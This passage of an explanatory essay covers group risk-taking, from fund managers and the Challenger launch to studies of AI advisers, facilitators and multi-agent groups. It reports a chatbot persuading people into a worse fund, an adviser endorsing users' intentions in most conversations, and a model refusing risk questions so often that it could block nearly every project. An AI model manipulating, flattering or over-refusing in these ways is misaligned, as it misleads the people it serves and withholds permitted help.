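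Keith Brown, W. V. Harlow and Laura Starks tested this idea in 1996 with 334 growth-oriented mutual funds, using returns from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were losing at midyear increased their volatility more than winning funds did. But when Jeffrey Busse repeated the analysis in 2001 with daily instead of monthly returns, the effect disappeared. In 2009 Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele found that losing managers tended to take more risk when jobs were fairly safe and bonuses mattered most, but less when a falling market put their jobs in danger. This pattern resembles March and Shapira's two reference points, and it could explain why an average over many years shows little effect.

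Leaders sometimes take risks, too. Boyle and Shapira's *The Liability of Leading* studied a tournament of champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and found that leaders stayed focused on the target, while followers shifted their attention between the target and survival. Shapira told HuffPost (2011) that people in the lead often take unnecessary risks because they care too much about winning what is in front of them.

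Competition for reputation can instead make managers copy one another. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 how this can happen even when managers have useful information of their own. In their model, able managers tend to notice the same facts, while less able ones respond to noise. An employer who sees two managers agree therefore has some reason to think both are able.

Suppose two managers in turn decide whether to make similar investments, which will either both succeed or both fail. Success and failure are equally likely. Each manager has a 50% chance of being able, and neither knows whether they are. Able managers all receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time. The others each receive an independent signal that is right half the time. If the employer assumes that both managers followed their signals, the chance that the second is able is as follows.

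| The second manager | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the first | 53% | 13% |

Suppose the first manager invests and the second receives an unfavourable signal. The two signals cancel out, so the investment has a 50% chance of success. The second manager can expect a reputation of 56% after investing and 33% after declining, and so invests. An employer who understands this incentive will learn nothing from the agreement, but the second manager's reputation then stays at 50%, still better than 33%.

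The saying that nobody was ever fired for buying an IBM computer, which Rabin and Bazerman quote, describes the same calculation. Copying can make a company bolder or more cautious, depending on what the first manager does. Either way, it makes projects more likely to fail together, so having many of them protects the company much less. Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found in 1999 that younger fund managers, who were more likely to lose their jobs after poor results, held more conventional portfolios. This fits the theory, although inexperienced managers might also copy others because they expect to learn something.

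### Learning from failure and promoting success

An organization that repeats what has worked and drops what has failed can look risk averse even if nobody in it dislikes risk. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on any stove lid, hot or cold.

Suppose a manager keeps making investments like Thaler's, one after another, until her total result is negative, and then gives them up for good. Let q be the chance that the total ever falls $1 million below where it started. The first investment fails half the time, which is enough to make her stop. If it succeeds, the total is up $2 million and has to fall by $1 million three times over before she stops. Therefore

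q = ½ + ½q³,

which gives q ≈ 0.62. About 62% of such managers would eventually abandon an investment that makes money on average. If the chance of success were 30%, so that the investments lost money on average, every manager would eventually stop.

The mistakes run in one direction because managers who overrate an investment keep making it and discover their error, while those who underrate it stop investing and never learn they were wrong. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who choose an option less often when it seems inferior but don't abandon it. Sharing results can help. If 23 divisions each made one investment and judged it by their combined total, they would see a loss only 4.7% of the time.

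Learning could also explain the evidence on targets. Denrell (2008), in *Organizational risk taking*, shows that organizations can produce the observed U-shaped relation between risk and performance just by avoiding activities that have gone badly. Researchers usually attribute this relation to changes in risk preferences. A correlation between a firm's results and its risk-taking is therefore weak evidence that its managers' attitudes have changed.

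Promotion can alter a company's attitude to risk by changing who makes the decisions. A company might have 100 managers, of whom 80 are cautious and each earn it $1 million a year for certain. The other 20 are bold, and each has an even chance of making $3 million or losing $2 million, an average gain of $0.5 million. If the company promotes the ten managers with the best results after a year, it will probably promote only bold ones, because about ten of them will have made $3 million. Bold managers will then fill its senior ranks, even though most of its managers are cautious and the cautious ones earn more on average.

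A company that dismisses anyone who makes a loss will instead become more cautious. After three years, only two or three of the 20 bold managers will remain on average, and about 97% of all the remaining managers will be cautious. Many companies might do both, firing junior managers for failures and choosing top executives for spectacular successes. That could be another reason, besides the ability to pool the investments, why Thaler's chief executive was so much keener on them than the division heads were.

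Lucky managers may also mistake their luck for skill. According to Thaler, Daniel Kahneman used to say that Israeli officers needed both overconfidence and luck to become generals. This is an anecdote, and the arithmetic shows only the effect selection can have. To measure that effect in real companies, a researcher would need to know how much risk the passed-over managers had taken.

### Accepting risk by small steps

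Organizations can also come to accept a large risk through a series of small decisions. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of the booster rockets on an unusually cold morning.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the history of the shuttle's booster seals in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers first found a seal damaged by hot gas after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for no such damage. They studied it, concluded that the safety margin was sufficient, and approved further flights. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". She argues that most people involved were following NASA's procedures,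 and rejects the view that managers knowingly broke the rules to stay on schedule.

Small increases in accepted risk compound quickly. If a group will accept a risk up to 20% higher than the last one it accepted, ten increases of 20% would take it from a 0.5% chance of disaster to 3.1%, a risk it might never have accepted in one step. A run of successes is also less reassuring than it seems. Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight, and if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there was a 38% chance that the first 24 would all succeed.

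Vaughan's detailed account of meetings and documents is good evidence that careful people can reach a dangerous decision in this way. It can't show how often they do, because she chose a case that ended in disaster, and many organizations may accept small anomalies for years without harm.

The history is also weak evidence that anyone's taste for risk changed, because those who approved the flights generally believed the seals were safe enough. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

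The gap between the group and some of its members was clearest on the evening before the launch. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and its engineers who knew the seals best recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation and approved the launch after a private discussion.

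## AI advisers in human groups

An AI adviser, like Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, makes recommendations, and other people decide. Its effect on a group depends on how bold or cautious its advice is, how closely members follow it, and how the group combines their revised views.

### Risk attitudes in AI advice

Most AI advisers are now large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They gain and lose nothing from people's choices, but their advice can still favour risk or caution. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 models and compared 547 people with the 29 models that answered capably and consistently enough. On average, the models were slightly more risk averse than the people, and they varied less.

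Each model answered survey questions about activities such as skydiving, chose between gambles and sure sums, and advised people on dilemmas they had described, such as whether to pay for training and start a new career. Models with bolder survey answers also gave bolder advice, but their choices about gambles did not predict their advice. When the gambles were small, many models calculated the expected values and picked the higher one. Models differed more when the prizes were larger, but those differences did not predict their advice either. Most of Anthropic's Claude models, for example, were relatively bold in the survey and relatively cautious with large gambles. Offering choices between gambles and sure sums, the usual laboratory method for measuring a person's risk attitude, therefore seems a poor way to choose an AI adviser.

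Models' responses to gambles have changed. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI's models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and varied the sure amount they could take instead. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5. This method also gives 9.5 for a risk-neutral chooser, because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens.

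Models that look almost risk neutral with small sums can be more cautious with large ones. Claude Opus 5 valued an even chance of $5 or $15 at about 5% less than its expected value of $10, and an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at about 15% less than its expected value. These figures imply a risk tolerance of about $25 on the small gamble and nearly $8 million on the large one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from no discount on the small gamble to about 8% on the large one.

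A model's caution can also depend on who will receive the money. Five of the nine models that Mikaelson and colleagues compared were more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 valued the 20-token gamble at 9.6 tokens for itself and 7.8 for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol valued it the same for both. Asking a model what it would choose for itself can therefore understate how cautious it will be when choosing for a client.

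Most of the leading models gave stable answers when the wording or layout of the question changed. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that this is because the models increasingly calculate expected values, which don't depend on how the question is phrased. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as its valuation of the gamble moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time.

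Instructions can change a model's attitude to risk much more than rewording does. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. By the test's standard categories, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 22.7 (average) with a plain prompt, 44.6 (high) with a prompt that encouraged risk and 15.9 (low) with one that encouraged caution. Further training on examples of the desired choices changed the models' attitudes more reliably than prompts did. A bank that sets up its own AI adviser can therefore choose how bold the adviser is, perhaps without its customers knowing.

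The role of safety training is less clear. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that it may make models more cautious as the stakes rise, but also that models may have learned this pattern from human writing. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the instruction-trained versions of two models scored slightly lower than the versions without that training (22.7 against 26.9, and 25.6 against 27.8). This fits the idea that safety training adds caution, but instruction training teaches many things besides safety.

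### How much of the advice people follow

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 400 South Korean employees in spring 2024. Each employee divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, knowing that a bonus would depend on the portfolio's simulated performance. They then saw one of two AI recommendations, chosen at random, and could revise their choice. Given the same information, GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o a conservative one.

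About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into employees' final portfolios (95% confidence interval 30–43%). For example, the aggressive recommendation put 40 percentage points more into high-risk products than the conservative one, and employees who received it ended up with about 14 points more in those products. The aggressive advice raised both expected return and risk, but it did not detectably change how much return people got for the risk they took. Adding a short explanation of the recommendation made no reliable difference.

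About a fifth of the employees changed nothing, and the rest moved about halfway to the recommendation on average. After deciding, 27% said that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, though this was true for only 3%. Those who were wrong about this had closed about 14% of the distance to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They may have followed the advice less because they were overconfident, or they may have rated their own portfolios more highly because they had decided to keep them.

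People also follow bad advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, a University of Bayreuth study, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For example, one fund might take $2 from each deposit and 10% of the final value, while the other takes $6 and 5%. With deposits of $100, the first leaves the investor with 98 × 0.90 = 88.2% of what the deposit would have earned without fees, and the second leaves 94 × 0.95 = 89.3%. Whatever the market does, the second fund is better for $100 deposits and the first is better for $50 deposits.

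In an experiment where one of two funds always paid more, a chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by 23.6 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by 29.3 points. Human advisers who earned a commission for persuading people had smaller effects in both directions. Presenting the chatbot as the product of a bank with a financial interest did not weaken its effect. Because no attitude to risk could justify choosing the worse fund, the experiment measures persuasion, not a change in taste for risk.

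In other settings, advice has had no detectable effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Those who talked to an AI adviser gave £25.80 on average, those who talked to another person £28.30, and those without advice £30.40. None of these differences was statistically significant, although people rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

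One likely reason is that the AI adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations, its suggestions averaged about £37, close to the human advisers' £36. It also endorsed the person's intentions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The Korean employees, by contrast, saw a fixed set of numbers that did not depend on their first choices.

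An influence as large as the one in Korea would also have been hard to detect in the giving experiment. If people had moved 37% of the way from £30.40 to a suggestion of £36.70, they would have given £2.30 more, but the margin of error on each average was about £4. The result is weak evidence that people ignore AI advice, and it concerns generosity rather than risk.

### One adviser for a whole committee

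All these people decided alone. To see how the same advice could affect a committee, suppose its five members want to put 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% of a fund into risky assets. They all consult one adviser, which recommends 70%, and each moves 37% of the way towards that figure. The most cautious member now wants 20 + 0.37 × (70 − 20) = 38.5%. The table also shows what happens if the adviser recommends 40% or 100%.

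| | Before advice | Adviser says 70% | Adviser says 40% | Adviser says 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious member | 20% | 38.5% | 27.4% | 49.6% |
| Second | 30% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 55.9% |
| Middle member | 40% | 51.1% | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Fourth | 50% | 57.4% | 46.3% | 68.5% |
| Boldest member | 60% | 63.7% | 52.6% | 74.8% |
| Average | 40% | 51.1% | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Members who want at least 50% | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

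When the adviser recommends 70%, the average rises from 40% to 51%. The distance between the boldest and most cautious members shrinks by 37%, from 40 points to about 25. Three of the five now want at least half the fund in risky assets, up from two, so a majority would approve a plan it would have rejected before. A unanimity rule would not necessarily prevent the shift, because all five members now want more than 35% in risky assets, whereas two originally wanted less.

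An extreme recommendation can take the committee outside its members' original range. If the adviser recommends 100%, the middle member ends up wanting 62%, more than the boldest member wanted at first. A committee that follows its middle member, as many groups in the lottery experiments did, would then choose 62%.

A moderate adviser can do the opposite. A recommendation of 40% leaves this committee's average unchanged and reduces the number who want at least 50% from two to one. A moderate adviser can also counteract polarization caused by discussion. Suppose the members talk first, and each then wants 10 points more than before. Their average is now 50%, and three of them want at least that much. If they then hear a recommendation of 40%, the average falls to 46%, and only two still want at least 50%.

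Using 37% as each member's weight on the advice is a simplification, because the figure is the average effect of receiving one recommendation instead of another. When Choi and colleagues measured how far each employee moved towards the recommendation, the average was 41%, including those who did not move. The exact weight matters because the middle member reaches 50% only if the weight is at least a third, and the confidence interval for the Korean estimate includes lower values.

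A committee in which one member ignores the recommendation of 70% and the other four move halfway toward it would match the Korean employees more closely. At least three members then want 50% or more, whichever member ignores it. But the members do not necessarily become more alike. If the most cautious member ignores the recommendation, their views range from 20% to 65%, which is wider than before.

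The adviser may also give different members different advice. Fish and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models gave bolder advice to people who were more willing to take risks, but these people had only described a dilemma in a few sentences. Maier and colleagues' adviser usually endorsed whatever each person already intended. In a longer conversation, an adviser like this could leave a committee as divided as before. If the members then discussed the advice they had received, each might cite the AI's support for a different plan.

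A company could also deliberately fit an adviser to each member. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, gave a model either 13 of a person's earlier choices between gambles or that person's written instructions. It correctly predicted 74% of the person's new choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the instructions. Advice based on such predictions would mostly preserve the members' differences, so it would shift the committee less than a shared recommendation would. But the model would mispredict about a quarter of choices, and people were not significantly better than chance at picking whether their earlier choices or their instructions would serve them better.

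Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, cite an earlier experiment in which groups relied too heavily on an AI's recommendations more often than individuals did. They suggest that some members treat the recommendation as a starting point, while others follow the crowd or want to avoid conflict. Members who have all consulted the same adviser might also mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

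No published experiment appears to have measured how much risk human groups take with and without an AI adviser. Such an experiment would need to record members' private choices before and after the advice, and to give some groups bold advice, some moderate advice and some none. It could also give the advice privately in some groups and to everyone together in others. The table estimates the effect on a committee by multiplying the effect on individuals. That estimate would be too low if members changed their choices more when they heard the advice together.

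### AI that runs the discussion

Researchers have tested AI more often as a facilitator, which helps a group talk without telling it what to choose. Several trials use a hidden-profile task, in which each member has only some of the facts about the options. The facts everyone has make a worse option look best, and the group can find the right one only if members share the facts that only they have.

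In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose which of three imaginary cities should host a sporting event. With one point for each good fact and minus one for each bad fact, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2. But each member saw a selection of facts that favoured the runner-up. In some groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, encouraging people to contribute and keeping track of the pros and cons. These groups mentioned on average 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Yet 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unaided groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

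The groups also made poor use of the facts they did share. If they had just added up those facts, about 60% would have chosen the best city, whether or not they had the AI. Members seem to have given too much weight to facts about the city they had each favoured at the start.

A newer facilitator did better in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. A system using GPT-5 followed the conversation and intervened only when it judged that this would help. It summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak, or argued against an option that the group seemed to be accepting too quickly. It was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without the AI and 56.5% with it. The improvement was the same whether the AI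 wrote to everyone or to each member privately.

Part of this gain may have come from members agreeing more often, since groups with an AI were more likely to be unanimous and a group counted as correct only if all three members made the right choice. When the AI wrote to everyone, members also shared more of the facts that only they knew about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 instead of 1.7. The two trials differed in group size, task, model and message timing, so it is hard to say why only the second found an improvement.

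A facilitator that brings out facts members had kept to themselves could make a group bolder or more cautious, depending on whether those facts were about advantages or dangers.

Facilitators can also influence a decision without recommending anything. In two studies reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but it changed where some of the money went. With one facilitator, the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in groups without an AI.

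Transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals when they summarized the discussion, which made those proposals more prominent and perhaps more respectable. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a facilitator could make an investment committee bolder by repeatedly restating one member's proposal to put 90% of a fund into shares, or more cautious if the proposal were for 10%.

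### AI that disagrees

A facilitator that looks for agreement may strengthen a group's leaning, while one that supplies missing arguments may weaken it. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches in discussions of Dutch climate policy. One AI summarized the conversation and pointed out common ground. The other used a national survey of over 12,000 people to identify a perspective that nobody in the group had voiced, and presented evidence for it.

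With the AI that sought common ground, the average view in two of the four groups became more extreme in the direction the group already leaned. Most groups became more moderate with the AI that added a missing perspective, and participants rated that AI higher for bringing in new arguments. Persuasive arguments theory would predict this result. However, the experiment had only 16 students and no groups without an AI, so it can't show whether the search for common ground caused polarization or merely failed to prevent it.

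An AI can also argue against another AI's advice. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. A model gave them predictions that were right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with few previous offences, because the researchers had removed such cases from its training data. In some groups, GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate against either the model's prediction or the majority's opinion.

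When the devil's advocate challenged the model's prediction and replied to members' comments, groups became better at following the model when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. Challenging the majority's view had no significant effect. The devil's advocate used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so a current model might argue more persuasively on either side.

A challenge of this kind could change the investment committee's decision. If it reduced the members' weight on the 70% recommendation from 37% to 20%, the middle member would want 46% of the fund in risky assets instead of 51%, and a majority would still oppose investing half. The same challenge to a moderate adviser could leave a polarized committee more extreme, because its members would move less toward the middle.

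People's opinions of an AI are a poor guide to whether it helps. Members who worked with the most effective devil's advocate gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings. In the charity study, participants preferred discussions with a facilitator and often said the facilitator made discussions more inclusive, but it did not make members' contributions more equal.

### AI with a veto or the power to launch

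Some organizations may go beyond advice and give a model a formal part in approving projects. Consider the three people described earlier, who would pay up to $300, $380 and $450 for a gamble. By majority vote, they would pay up to $380. If an AI that values the gamble at $250 has a veto, the group's limit falls to $250, which is lower than any person's own limit. If the AI instead values the gamble at $500, its veto changes nothing, but the power to buy the gamble on its own would raise the group's limit to $500, which is higher than any person's own limit.

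Without random error, a veto in this example matters only if the AI is more cautious than the committee, and a power to launch matters only if it is bolder. With random error, either power can matter in other cases too. Suppose each person independently approves 40% of projects, so a majority of the committee approves 35.2%, and an AI independently approves 70%. If a project needs approval from both the committee and the AI, only 24.6% pass. If either can launch a project, 80.6% go ahead. The same AI, with the same attitude to risk, makes the organization much more cautious when it has a veto and much bolder when it can launch projects.

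An AI model's veto offers less protection if the committee has already taken advice from the same model. If members followed a mistaken recommendation, the model is likely to repeat the mistake when it reviews the project. A company that wants an independent check would do better to keep the reviewing model out of the earlier discussion, or to use a reviewer that makes different errors from the adviser.

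Models can also refuse to answer. Mikaelson and colleagues report very high refusal rates for Claude Opus 5.5 on their questions about risk. Such a model could block nearly every project if projects need the AI's approval and a refusal counts as a no. If projects go ahead unless the AI objects, the same refusals would let nearly all of them through.

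## Groups made up of AI agents

Some groups consist entirely of AI agents, which are models that vote, trade or take other actions themselves. A company might have several agents discuss a loan and then vote on it, or average the portfolios they each propose. Even if all the agents are copies of one model, the group may decide differently from a single copy.

### Pairs of agents choosing how much risk to take

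The most direct evidence comes from Okada and colleagues, who gave the predator game described earlier to agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Like the people in the earlier version, each agent chose among nine boxes, from the safest to the riskiest, first alone and then with a partner. A player earns 1 point from box 1, 25 from box 5 and 81 from box 9, but loses 10 points instead if attacked. The agents had to learn the chance of an attack at each box from experience. If box 5 brings an attack 30% of the time, it yields an average of 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 10 = 14.5 points, and box 6 yields more unless its chance of an attack is above 47%.

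A short prompt set each agent's attitude to risk. When playing alone, "risky" agents chose box 7.18 on average, "neutral" ones 4.45 and "averse" ones 3.11. These labels describe how the agents behaved, which did not always match their prompts. The averse agents were prompted to seek the highest average payoff and to weigh gains and losses evenly, as a risk-neutral player would. Yet they earned only 7.7 points a round, about half as much as the risky agents. Agents instead prompted to prefer the safer option chose box 1 in every round.

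The table shows what happened when the agents played in pairs.

| Pair | Average choice alone | Average choice when paired | Average shared position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky and risky | 7.18 | 6.93 | 7.07 |
| Risky and neutral | 5.80 | 5.76 | 5.98 |
| Risky and averse | 5.21 | 5.67 | 5.86 |
| Averse and neutral | 3.72 | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Agents with no attitude prompt | 4.26 | 4.01 | 4.19 |
| People | 4.94 | 4.85 | 5.06 |

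The shared position is a poor guide to whether pairing changed the agents' choices, because the game rounded half-boxes up. Agents with no attitude prompt made a small cautious shift when paired, with their choices falling by 0.25 of a box, but their shared position was only 0.07 of a box below their average choice when alone.

When a risky agent was paired with an averse one, their average choice rose from 5.21 boxes to 5.67, which was bolder but still well within the pair's original range of 3.22 to 7.20. The main reason is that cautious agents moved further towards their partners than bold ones did. Across all the prompted pairs, the more cautious agent moved about 0.67 of a box towards its partner and the bolder one about 0.36, which raised the average choice by 0.15. Among people, the cautious partner moved 0.34 and the bold one 0.54, which lowered the average by 0.10.

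The averse agents may have made this shift because they learned which boxes pay best, rather than because they became more tolerant of risk. They had been giving up a lot of points, and a bold partner took them to boxes where they could find that out. Risky agents paired with each other became slightly more cautious and earned more than they had alone, which also looks like learning. The agents with no attitude prompt don't fit this explanation, since they became more cautious and earned slightly less. Every agent also played alone first, so some of the change in each kind of pair may have come from practice.

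People and agents both moved towards their partners, but agents moved less. A person who had chosen four boxes further forward than their partner tended to move back by about 1.5 boxes in the next round, while an agent moved back by about 0.3. People also responded to their partner's latest move, but agents showed no detectable response. Okada and colleagues estimated that people gave their partner's expected choice an average weight of 0.34, compared with 0.21 for agents, and that 42% of the agents gave it no weight or moved the other way. An agent that starts bold may therefore stay bold even after its partner makes a concession.

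Agents with no attitude prompt also differed from each other much less than people do. The standard deviation of their average choices was 0.70, compared with 1.36 for people, and the spread of their estimated risk preferences was also a little over half that of people. A committee of such agents would have less disagreement to settle, but its members' attitudes would cover a narrower range, so a smaller shift could take the committee outside that range.

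### Simulated advisers facing losses

Kertzer and colleagues' foreign-policy experiments, described earlier, found that people deciding in groups were about as biased as people deciding alone. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with GPT-4o agents in place of people. They copied the make-up of 406 groups of equals and 365 groups with a leader, and gave each agent a personality based on a survey respondent's answers. The agents talked in a chatroom and then recorded their decisions privately. The group's decision was the median answer in groups of equals and the leader's answer in groups with a leader.

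In one task, a disease threatens 600 people. One policy saves 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 on average. People and AI agents both chose the gamble more often when the task described the outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved. This happened whether they decided alone, among equals or with a leader.

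Across three tasks and two kinds of group, the treatment moved agents in the same direction as people in five of six comparisons. The exception was a test of whether groups with a leader think less of a proposal when it comes from a rival country. The effect sizes matched less well, and the difference between agents and people was statistically significant in three of the six comparisons.

These results show how groups respond to wording, but not whether groups take more risk than individuals. Suppose the loss wording raises the share of lone agents choosing the gamble from 30% to 60%, and the share of groups from 50% to 80%. The wording has the same effect on both, an increase of 30 percentage points, but groups choose the gamble more often than lone agents under either wording.

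In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues describe, agents rarely changed their positions and mostly found new reasons for them. In one group of five, four members preferred the certain policy and one preferred the gamble. After several rounds, none of them had changed their preference, though the dissenter accepted the group's choice. These transcripts are selected examples, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how often agents changed their minds across all the groups.

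If agents typically hold to their initial preferences this firmly, the group's decision depends almost entirely on those preferences and the approval rule. The group of five would choose the certain policy by majority vote, but it would gamble if any one member could commit the group to the gamble.

The prompts told agents to stay in character, which may have caused some of this stubbornness. On the disease task, the agents ended with more disagreement than the people did. The average variance within groups of equals was 0.20 for agents and 0.13 for people, where 0 means that everyone agrees. On the other two tasks, the agents had the same instructions but disagreed less than the people did.

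### How a slight leaning can become a consensus

Agents that do respond to one another can turn a weak individual preference into a strong collective one. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with a model that physicists first used for magnets. Suppose agents choose repeatedly between options A and B, and after each round they see what the others chose. Let m be the share choosing A minus the share choosing B, so that m is 1 if everyone chooses A and −1 if everyone chooses B. In a simplified form of the model, the next round's value is

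m(t + 1) = tanh[(c m(t) + h)/T],

where c is the total pull of the other agents' choices, h is each agent's own leaning towards A, and T is the amount of randomness in its choices. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose h is 0.05 and T is 1. Without any influence, 52.5% of agents would choose A. If c is 0.5, the share rises to about 55% and stops there. If c is 2, each small increase in support for A causes a larger one in the next round. The share goes from 52.5% to 57%, 67%, 81%, 93% and 97%, and settles at about 98%. The behaviour changes when c/T passes 1. If c stays at 2, raising T to 4 lowers c/T to 0.5, and only about 51% of agents choose A.

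This calculation describes a very large group. In a small one, chance can easily outweigh such a slight leaning. If 11 agents each independently have a 52.5% chance of choosing A, B will start with a majority about 43% of the time. Conformity could then lead the whole group to choose B, even though every member leans slightly towards A.

To test the idea on investment advice, Okawa had ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano each propose a portfolio of shares, look at the others' proposals and revise their own over seven rounds. Okawa measured bias as the share of money in American companies. When the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a language model's output, was below about 0.5, the groups quickly settled on portfolios that were heavily American and earned lower returns. Groups at higher temperatures were less prone to this.

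A low temperature also makes a single agent more consistent, so it could produce a strong bias without any conformity. The agents had not seen one another's proposals before the first round, and the bias grew after it, which is better evidence that interaction had an effect. It is less clear that conformity explains the growth. When Okawa estimated conformity from a different task, about assigning jobs to men and women, the GPT models scored below zero, meaning that they tended to move away from the others' choices, while Llama and DeepSeek models conformed.

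Mixing different agents weakens the effect, because they don't all respond to the group in the same way. Okawa varied how strongly agents in groups of three leaned towards one option. Groups of identical models ended with values of m between −0.7 and 0.5, while groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. Mixing agents with different temperatures also reduced the bias in the investment task. A company that wants its group of agents to reflect their individual judgments could therefore mix models, which would reduce the distortion but not remove it.

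### Preferences that no single agent has

In Okawa's model, interaction strengthens a leaning the agents already have. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can also create or reverse a preference. They used a naming game in which two agents, drawn at random from a larger group, each choose one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five meetings, and the rules favour neither word.

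A group can develop a preference because agents' first choices don't show how they will respond to experience. Suppose two agents each start with an even chance of choosing A or B. They repeat a word that has just matched, but after a mismatch each chooses A 60% of the time. On the first try, they match on A 25% of the time and on B 25% of the time. After a mismatch, they match on A with a probability of 36% and on B with a probability of 16%, and otherwise they try again. A mismatch therefore leads eventually to A with a probability of 0.36/0.52, or 69%. Overall, the pair settles on A

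0.25 + 0.5 × 0.69 ≈ 60%

of the time, although neither agent preferred it at first. If each agent initially chose A only 45% of the time, the pair would still settle on A about 55% of the time. The interaction would then have overturned the preference that both agents started with.

Flint and colleagues found both patterns in groups of 24 agents. They measured how each of four models responded to every possible memory, then used these responses to simulate groups of different sizes. GPT-4o, for example, had no initial preference between "White" and "African". The table shows how often its groups settled on "African".

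| Number of agents | Groups settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches can spread either word to everyone. In a large group, chance matches tend to cancel out, and a slight imbalance in how agents respond to mismatches has time to determine the result. Majority voting has a similar effect, but it can only strengthen a leaning that members already have.

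The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Group size could also change which word won. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". A company that tested its agents one at a time or in groups of three could therefore miss a preference that appears only in larger groups.

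The direction also depended on the model. All four models had nearly the same initial preferences, but agents based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". In a few cases, large Llama groups never agreed on a word. The effect of group size remained when agents could exchange short explanations of their choices, which is closer to a real discussion.

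### Accepting harm for the greater good

Discussion among agents can also change their moral judgments. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to rate how acceptable actions such as pushing one person to their death to save five were. Copies of a model first answered alone, then discussed the dilemmas in pairs or groups of three for six rounds, aiming for a shared judgment.

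In groups, all six models became more willing to accept direct harm for a greater benefit, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Across the models, being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher acceptability rating for such harm by about 1.8. Groups of three shifted no further than pairs. Ratings did not change significantly for less direct harms, such as flipping a switch that will kill one person and save several.

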